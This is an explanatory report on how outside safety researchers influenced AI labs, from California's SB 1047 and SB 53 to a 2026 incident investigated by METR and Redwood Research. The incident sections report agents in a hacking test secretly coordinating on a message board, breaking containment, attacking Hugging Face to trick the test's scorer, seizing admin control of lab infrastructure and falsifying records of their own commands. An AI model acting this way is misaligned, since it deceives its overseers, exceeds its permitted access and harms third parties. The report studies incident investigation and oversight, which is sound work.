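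Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, became interested in AI risk partly through personal contacts. In 2023 he attended a series of "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how someone asked the writer's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later she heard that he had taken it seriously and was looking for ways to help.

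Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and the full bill in February 2024. It would have required companies to test their most powerful models, those costing over $100 million to train, for the ability to cause critical harm, and to take precautions against it. It would also have given legal protection to lab employees who reported dangers.

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors: Encode Justice, a youth group; Economic Security Action California, which wanted a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups; and the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

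Hendrycks's group probably contributed much of the technical content. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article, claims that the group drafted the bill "in all but name". It quotes the group's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as saying that the group set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. The Astral Codex Ten post, which supports the bill, also credits the sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. Outside safety researchers therefore had a lot of influence on the first text, but their tie was to a legislator who needed expertise, not to an AI lab leader.

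### Anthropic's two letters

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee considering the bill. The company didn't support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all its proposed changes.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company for large penalties because its safety plan fell short of a standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to make companies publish safety plans and tell the truth about them, but to let the companies decide what went in them. If a catastrophe followed, a court could then consider how good the plan had been.

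The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August, 23 days after the letter. In a second letter, which Dario Amodei sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described what had changed and what hadn't:

| Anthropic's request in July | Result by 21 August |
|---|---|
| Let companies decide what goes into their safety plans | Largely adopted, but with mandatory outside audits |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Largely adopted, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
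| Let the quality of a company's plan affect its liability after a catastrophe | Adopted |
| Abolish a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove customer checks for large purchases of cloud computing | Not adopted |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not adopted to Anthropic's satisfaction |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | Not adopted |

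Amodei called the new version "halfway" between the original bill and the one Anthropic had suggested. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said he wasn't certain, and he didn't ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic had headed its July letter "Support if amended", but gave no position in the heading of its August letter. The Astral Codex Ten post still counts Anthropic among the bill's eventual supporters.

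There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill's text. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* attributes to Anthropic one of the largest changes, which stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. But Wiener had a reason to advertise the concession, since it made the bill look moderate. In Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, he says he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry", so the company may not have been decisive on every point.

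A role for friendship is harder to find. Anthropic made its requests in a formal letter to a committee chair, copied to Wiener, and any company could have done the same. Its reputation among people who worry about AI risk probably made its conditional offer more valuable. Wiener could have cited an endorsement from a lab the sponsors respected to answer critics who called the bill unworkable. A lab that opposed the bill outright had no such endorsement to offer.

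Private contact hadn't settled the disagreement earlier. Amodei told Newsom that the bill's proponents had underrated the danger of burdensome rules "until very late in the process". He may have warned some of them privately without persuading them, or the two sides may have said little to each other until the text was public. Anthropic's letter suggesting amendments spread informally. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says its writer found the letter through a link in a Slack chat group and didn't know the full route it had taken. By then Anthropic had already made its case to the committee.

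Ties to the safety community may also have influenced Anthropic through its staff. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, notes by the maker of a film about the bill, reports that safety-conscious employees wanted Anthropic to support the bill, while Amazon, a major investor, disliked its customer checks for cloud computing. The film-maker thinks Anthropic took a middle position to please both. This fits the July letter, in which Anthropic asked legislators to delete those checks, though the company's stated reason was that federal rules already covered them.

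Anthropic seems to have had more influence on the bill than the bill's backers had on Anthropic. The company at first refused to support the bill, and cautiously approved of it only after legislators had met many of its demands.

Elon Musk is the clearest case of a lab leader whose tie to a safety researcher may have moved him towards the bill. Hendrycks was the safety adviser to Musk's company, xAI, which supported SB 1047. The film-maker attributes Musk's support to this connection, and the Astral Codex Ten post guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit. But neither cites Musk's own account, and Musk had worried about AI for years, so he might have backed the bill anyway.

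Opponents also attacked connections like this. According to the post, Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in shares of an AI company after critics used them to allege a conflict of interest.

### From amendments to veto

OpenAI sent Wiener a letter on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. The letter, headed "Oppose", argued for federal regulation instead (OpenAI, 2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener could make some of the specific changes Anthropic had asked for, but he had little to offer OpenAI because it objected to any state law of this kind.

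The amendments didn't win over the bill's critics in Congress either. Just before the committee passed the bill, eight Democratic members from California had urged Newsom to veto it. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

The opposition had its own network. The film-maker traced some of its arguments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and from her to members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's start-up. But people can share an argument because they find it convincing, and the film-maker also met many start-up founders who were sincerely worried about open-source AI.

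The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

The Astral Codex Ten post, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, doubts this explanation. It points to Ron Conway, an investor and close ally of Newsom who apparently lobbied against the bill. In 2021 Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office and helped rally technology companies behind it. The post's writer admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. OpenAI and senior members of Newsom's own party had also openly objected to it, and Newsom may simply have agreed with them. Conway got the result he wanted, but no public evidence shows that he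 caused it.

The bill's backers had more influence during the drafting than at the end. Wiener was discussing AI safety by March 2023, about a year and a half before the Assembly voted. In that time an outsider could suggest a clause, hear what was wrong with it and revise it. Legislators could also compromise, for example by giving companies freedom over their safety plans while keeping the outside audits that the bill's backers wanted.

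Once the bill reached Newsom, its wording was fixed. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and a poll whose wording both sides had helped to agree on found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. But the people who had known Newsom longest often opposed it. The Astral Codex Ten post concedes that the opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the safety movement was too young to have done so.

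An outside researcher's friendship with the person who drafts a rule may be of little use when someone else makes the final decision. Here, the researcher would have needed a tie to Newsom before September, and few people in AI safety seem to have had one.

### SB 53 and the labs' new positions

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced a group of advisers on AI rules, including Li. Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53, which became law a year later. The new law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's mandatory audits and liability rules. Companies generally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested without success in 2024.

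Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after considering what it called the lessons of SB 1047, though it still preferred federal rules. The endorsement probably required little sacrifice from the company. KQED reported that Anthropic believed it already made the disclosures about risks and testing that the law requires. The law also resembles the core of Anthropic's own July 2024 proposal, under which the state would make firms publish their plans and enforce honesty about them.

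The safety groups and Anthropic ended up closer on legislation, but their social ties may have had little to do with it. After Newsom's veto, any sponsor who wanted his signature had a strong reason to ask for less. Anthropic could support the narrower law without changing its position, since it had argued for something similar the year before.

OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against SB 53 and again argued for national rules, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*. A leading figure in AI safety also told TechCrunch of a growing split between OpenAI's government affairs team and its researchers. If so, an outsider might be on excellent terms with the company's safety staff, and agree with them about the risks, but have no influence on its lobbying.

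The law has since given critics a new way to challenge labs. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said proxy tests and its internal experts supported its judgement. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, accused the company of calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. The public evidence doesn't establish who was right, but Calvin could compare OpenAI's published framework with its conduct and raise the question without a friend at the company.

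### Subpoenas for private messages

On a Tuesday in 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI while he and his wife were having dinner at home. According to Roth's *OpenAI Served Subpoena to AI Regulation Advocate via Police Visit*, the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI also asked Encode for communications about its work on SB 53. Calvin said he didn't hand over any of the documents.

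OpenAI issued the subpoena in its court fight with Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to understand why Encode had joined Musk's side, an explanation OpenAI points to in The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door*. Calvin saw the subpoena as an attempt to use an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill that legislators were still debating.

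Several other nonprofits received similar demands. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that many of the subpoenas covered links to Musk, but also seemed to require the name of every funder and all documents and messages about OpenAI's restructuring. This went well beyond asking whether Musk was funding the campaigns. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, joked in a post quoted by The Decoder that he would have answered that question with "man I wish". He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring.

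OpenAI's demand for messages with former employees could damage informal ties whatever its motive. Neither Calvin nor Johnston could know that motive, and a company in a lawsuit may have good reasons to look for an opponent's hidden allies. But someone who had left OpenAI and talked privately with Encode now had to worry that the company might read the conversation, and a former employee considering such a talk might reasonably decide against it.

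Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected in a public post quoted by The Verge. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that this "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He added that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Fortune (2025) reported that Helen Toner thought some of what the company did was great but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

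Achiam's post shows that outside critics had at least one fairly senior sympathiser at OpenAI. But he didn't control the lawyers, and there's no sign that OpenAI withdrew a subpoena because of it. He also spoke only after Calvin had made the matter public. If any of Calvin's friends at OpenAI tried to stop the subpoena privately, they failed.

### Political committees

Technology companies and investors have also funded super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. These committees call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that favour Anthropic.

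Anthropic got early money from some of the safety movement's biggest donors, but the history of SB 1047 fits poorly with the accusation that the safety community's ties to the company are evidence of a commercial plot. The movement's own groups sponsored the bill, which Anthropic at first declined to support and then got legislators to weaken.

Some safety advocates worry that the movement is too close to the labs. In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Daniel Kokotajlo warns that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose rules that would hurt them. He didn't give an example, and the sponsors of SB 1047 were willing to upset most of the large labs. His warning may apply better to people who don't sponsor bills for fear of losing their access to the labs.

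The committees have made the two sides much more hostile to each other in public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who started a super PAC of his own, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". Merve Hickok, who runs an AI fairness non-profit, said money from both camps had polarised the field and that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

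The effect on private friendships is less clear. An OpenAI researcher may still have dinner with an outside critic while a committee backed by the company attacks that critic, but both now have more reason to keep the friendship quiet. Safety groups also have less reason to rely on private persuasion, and some have turned to the public. According to the Inquirer article, they now pay popular YouTube and TikTok creators to make videos, after a decade in which donors spent heavily on persuading elite institutions.

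### Lab employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people who worked at leading labs, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence.

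Outside safety researchers had been asking for something like this for years. In 2023, Anthropic and other labs declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. The new statement was more modest. Its signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not call for an immediate pause. Still, it brought people with authority inside the labs closer to a position that many of their outside friends had long held.

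The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably did more to persuade Altman, and many of the people who signed, than any recent call from an outside researcher. OpenAI had disclosed the breach only a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that it rattled Altman, who later said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. Years of conversation between insiders and outsiders may also have made the signers more receptive.

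## How quickly were trusted outsiders brought in after the Hugging Face attack?

On 29 July 2026, the day after lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who joined them as a METR contractor. They started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, nine days after the company found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

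The attack grew out of a routine test of hacking skills that OpenAI was running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model. The test environment should have had no internet access, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 copies of the models had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in the attack, mostly to find information that would help them trick the test's automatic scorer.

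### Before the outsiders arrived

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were leaving one another messages, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of some software in the research environment. OpenAI took that installation offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents in the resumed tests then attacked Hugging Face.

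An outside researcher who could call the chief executive could have done little about those decisions. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. A friend on the team that noticed it in May would have been a better source, but would probably have had to break a confidentiality agreement to mention it, and might not have thought it important enough to bring up.

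Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack, but it did not know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own systems, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

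OpenAI made its first round of emergency decisions before it reached an agreement with the three researchers. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test and cut the research environment's internet access, and on 21 July it told the public. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and any models derived from it.

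OpenAI did have other outside help by then. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been working with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike "since the early days of the incident response". CrowdStrike was among the experts OpenAI had retained to assist its lawyers. A company that urgently needs its networks checked can hire a specialist firm without having informal ties to it, and will usually have more control over what a paid adviser publishes. The safety researchers' job was to explain why the agents had behaved as they did, which OpenAI may have considered less urgent.

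### How the invitation came about

It is unclear who first suggested bringing in METR and Redwood. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents of this kind, and OpenAI reached its agreement with the researchers the next day. The two sides had probably been talking before the proposal was published, because they would have needed more than a day to settle the scope and terms. Someone at OpenAI may have called a friend at METR soon after 20 July, but there is no public record of such a call.

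Earlier working relations probably sped up the agreement. METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only the month before, so the two organisations had already shared secrets and reviewed drafts together. METR also already had policies on payment and free use of models. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled questions in METR's post. By contrast, METR's risk report on four companies had taken months to arrange.

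OpenAI had other reasons to act fast. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. People were likely to distrust OpenAI's account of the attack, and a respected outside group could make it more believable. Cotra later said that companies in general may sign such contracts with METR because their own researchers think it is a good idea, or because they have fixed a problem and want to prove it to outsiders.

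Few other groups could have done the work at such short notice, so METR's skills may explain the invitation as well as its contacts do. The working relationship between the two organisations is also much better documented than any friendship.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. The researchers made three visits, totaling six days, because they were still unsure after each of the first two how much of the incident they had seen. Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had the contents of the message board.

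| Visit | Evidence available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full message board | What the agents discussed, but not how well they really coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | How the agents' joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

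Cotra described the visits in Dwarkesh's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*. Before visiting, she and her colleagues thought perhaps three models were involved, but they immediately saw that the incident was far larger. On the first visit they interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers and wrote part of a draft. They sent OpenAI the draft on 1 August, with a warning that they didn't know how OpenAI had selected the transcripts or what was missing.

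On 3 August they gave OpenAI a detailed list of the data they would need to be sure of seeing everything relevant. They also offered to proceed without it, as long as their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting the data would have taken substantial extra time, but invited them back to ask questions about how it had assembled the existing data.

On their second visit, the researchers checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the researchers could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the researchers had about 30% of the relevant activity.

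OpenAI reported this result on 12 August and invited the researchers back to study a fuller set of transcripts it had collected. The next day they sent a new request, based on the one from 3 August, and OpenAI agreed to most of it. This time they could trace almost all of a new sample of messages. They estimated that the agents in the fuller set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although some of the transcripts had small gaps.

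The new material changed the findings substantially. Before the third visit, the researchers knew that the agents had names and sent one another orders and vetoes, but Cotra said they couldn't tell how much of this was real organisation and how much was "weird play-acting". They had even thought one name referred to a phase of a project, when it belonged to an agent assigning work to hundreds of others. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could trace an idea from the agent that proposed it to the agents that improved it.

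They also learned that in at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and an earlier search for deception had missed them. This mattered because one of the questions they had agreed to answer was whether the agents tried to conceal their actions.

The check on 100 messages is the best evidence that the outsiders changed something OpenAI did. OpenAI had turned down the wider search on 3 August. After the researchers showed how much they were missing, it repeated their test, accepted the result and supplied most of what they had asked for. It might have collected the transcripts anyway for its own ongoing investigation, but it had recently said the work would take too long, so the check probably made a difference.

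The visits also show how little a careful investigator can learn in two days. If OpenAI had needed advice on 1 August about how well its agents could coordinate, the researchers would have had to guess. They could still have given useful advice on some decisions. For example, they could have seen that the test environment was unsafe without reading 1,300 transcripts.

The researchers also needed a way to read the additional evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and by the third visit OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An outsider who had only the trust of OpenAI's leaders could not have done this work from home.

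### What the researchers could ask and publish

The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main things they did, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
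6. Did different copies of the models work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question to be added to those taken from METR's proposal. It also set the dates. It chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator control of the software that agents used as a message board that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then.

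The dates excluded two important episodes. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of the agents in the July episode ran on an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's planned next flagship. The researchers learned about much of this only from OpenAI's public statements.

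Wijk and colleagues also had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another one.

The day before the agreement, METR had asked for much more. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. The outside researchers read transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers. They couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had locked that model away from its own researchers too. METR had accepted in its post that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that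 a narrower one could produce basic facts sooner, so it may have seen the agreement as a reasonable first step.

OpenAI paid the researchers nothing, in line with METR's usual policy, but it let them use its models for free, which they estimate would otherwise have cost about $400,000. Using the models created another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and copies of it had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

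OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the agreement's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. It also removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text mentions a redaction.

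OpenAI received six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August, and the last rounds of redactions and edits took about a week. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Both reports came out on 26 August, along with OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Confidentiality also limited what the researchers could say in public debate while they worked. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Cotra appeared, interviewed Greenblatt during the investigation. Patel argued that a conspiracy among AI agents would fail as soon as one of them reported it. Greenblatt already knew of a case in which about 1,200 agents had shared a secret message board without any of them telling a human, but he couldn't mention it. Patel later conceded the point. Listeners to the first interview would have had no way of knowing that Greenblatt was holding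 back strong evidence.

### Staying on good terms

The researchers also disclose in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

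OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and in response the researchers corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone. OpenAI therefore had somewhat more influence over how the August report was presented, even if the conclusions stayed the same.

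Readers can't tell which passages, if any, the researchers softened, but the published report still presents its main findings clearly, including plenty that is bad for OpenAI. According to the report, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and usually joined in anyway. A search of all the transcripts found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

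Their worry about discouraging other companies was reasonable, since no law gave them a right to enter OpenAI's offices. Cotra told Dwarkesh Patel that METR has no formal authority and works under contracts with companies that choose to take part, so it has to consider whether companies will invite it back. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that concern affects the work, because the people who made the judgement calls also judged that those calls had not undermined the conclusions.

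### Was the investigation independent enough?

Critics of the report mostly blamed OpenAI. Some thought three people were far too few for such a large incident and that the period examined excluded its most worrying part. An agent that controls some of a lab's computers might hide there or copy itself elsewhere, and the researchers had no mandate to look into this. Patel made a similar complaint in his interview with Cotra. He thought it plausible, though unlikely, that agents had used their access to start a deployment that OpenAI didn't know about.

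Others objected to the word "independent". OpenAI chose the questions and dates, jointly or alone, and supplied the evidence and computing power. It could also redact the result and refuse to invite the researchers next time. One critic thought OpenAI had gained good publicity from an outside investigation without accepting real scrutiny, and wanted legislators to require investigations after serious enough incidents.

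A more pointed criticism was that the researchers should have resigned. OpenAI had publicly announced their involvement on 29 July, so a resignation would have embarrassed it. They might have used that threat to demand the earlier transcripts or a search of the training data. But if OpenAI had refused and they had left, its own account would have been the only one. The researchers instead told OpenAI which evidence was missing and reserved the right to say so in print. Within two weeks they had most of the missing data on the attack itself, but they did not get data from a wider range of dates or access to the model.

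The researchers' main defence was that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. OpenAI was still investigating the attack when they arrived, so its understanding developed alongside theirs. They thanked OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during a crisis, and said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI had also let them return twice when it could have held them to the original two days. Even some readers who disliked the restrictions thought the report was much better than a company's account alone.

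The precedent may be less helpful than the researchers hoped. Another lab can now invite METR after an accident and cite OpenAI's terms as normal, including the excluded dates and the ban on assessing remedies. But a lab that invites nobody will look worse than it would have before August 2026. Patel pointed out that the public knew about these agents only because they had attacked another company. OpenAI might have felt no need to bring in outsiders if the agents had stayed inside its own systems. Cotra agreed that the industry had no standard or mandatory process for reporting such incidents.

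### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made several large decisions about its models during and after the investigation. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The pause applied to models that OpenAI meant to release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

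| Date | OpenAI's decision | What the outside researchers had given it |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | Blocks the hacking test and shuts down the research models | Nothing under the agreement, which dates from 29 July |
| 18 August | Announces the two-week training pause | Four versions of the report, all written before the third visit |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned training run | The full report, published two days earlier |
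| By 25 September | Pauses most work on its most capable models | The full report |
| 28 September (date of press report) | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The full report |

The researchers' main findings came too late to have caused the August pause. On 19 August, a day after the announcement, they submitted the version based on their third visit. If the two weeks had already passed by the time of the announcement, the pause began no later than 4 August, when OpenAI had only early drafts that reached no confident conclusions. The researchers may have said something in conversation that worried OpenAI's staff, since they had been working in the same building. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to pause. It had known since 20 July that its agents had probably broken into another company, and it was dealing with the takeover of its own infrastructure.

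The restart on 28 August is a better test, because OpenAI had received the outsiders' full findings nine days earlier, which was clearly in time. The researchers could tell OpenAI how its agents had behaved. But the agreement had excluded the most important question before a restart, which was whether the new safeguards would work, so the researchers had no mandate to judge whether the company was ready to continue.

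OpenAI says only that the outsiders' assessment "informed its own analysis" of the incident. This fits the history of the missing transcripts, and a better understanding of the attack may have improved some of the security and monitoring measures in OpenAI's plan. The statement doesn't connect the outsiders' work to the pause or the restart.

Cotra disagreed with at least one of OpenAI's decisions, which was to lock away the research model. She told Dwarkesh Patel that this was a natural response to legal and public pressure, but that the model was "a tremendously useful scientific artifact". She wanted OpenAI's researchers, and ideally outsiders, to run experiments on it under much tighter security. She also thought it would be a mistake to respond to the attack by stopping tests of hacking skills. OpenAI had locked the model away before she arrived, and the researchers never got to use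 it. She may not have pressed the point privately, but OpenAI was evidently willing to go against the judgement of someone it had just trusted with its transcripts.

In a new incident on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

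A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The August report may have made OpenAI's staff take such results more seriously, since it detailed what agents could do once they ignored their limits. But the press accounts cite OpenAI's own tests and new incidents, which would have given the company good reason to stop the release even if METR and Redwood had never visited.

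The escape on 20 September came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. It isn't clear whether the agent belonged to that run, but OpenAI's controls had failed again, and the researchers who had studied the previous failure most closely had not been free to examine the repairs. If an agreement had let them do so, they would have had a chance to influence the 28 August decision to restart, but only if they finished within 12 days of their last visit.

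## Do written agreements give outsiders more than personal trust did?

OpenAI's written agreements with outside assessors contain some rights that a friend of the chief executive doesn't have, but OpenAI still decides most of what the assessors see. On 21 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher start work at OpenAI, in a pilot that ran until 11 August and tested whether outsiders could study a lab's safeguards from within. The Hugging Face investigation, which was separate, began on 29 July, while the two researchers were there. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised much wider access for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab for a period, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

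### The summer pilot

The researchers in the pilot studied the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

They found several new weaknesses in the system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes. This is a small but fairly clear case of outsiders changing something at a lab. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit and might have found some of the flaws itself, but probably not as soon.

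OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any removals. In the Hugging Face report, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. The same three organisations made both arrangements within weeks of each other, so how well they knew one another can't explain the difference. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

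OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role in the attack only on 20 July, so it had presumably arranged the pilot before then. Two outside safety researchers were therefore working at the company during the week of its emergency decisions. There is no sign that OpenAI asked their advice about the attack. Their task was to assess the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and working on site didn't give them a role in anything else.

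### The September promises

On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access".

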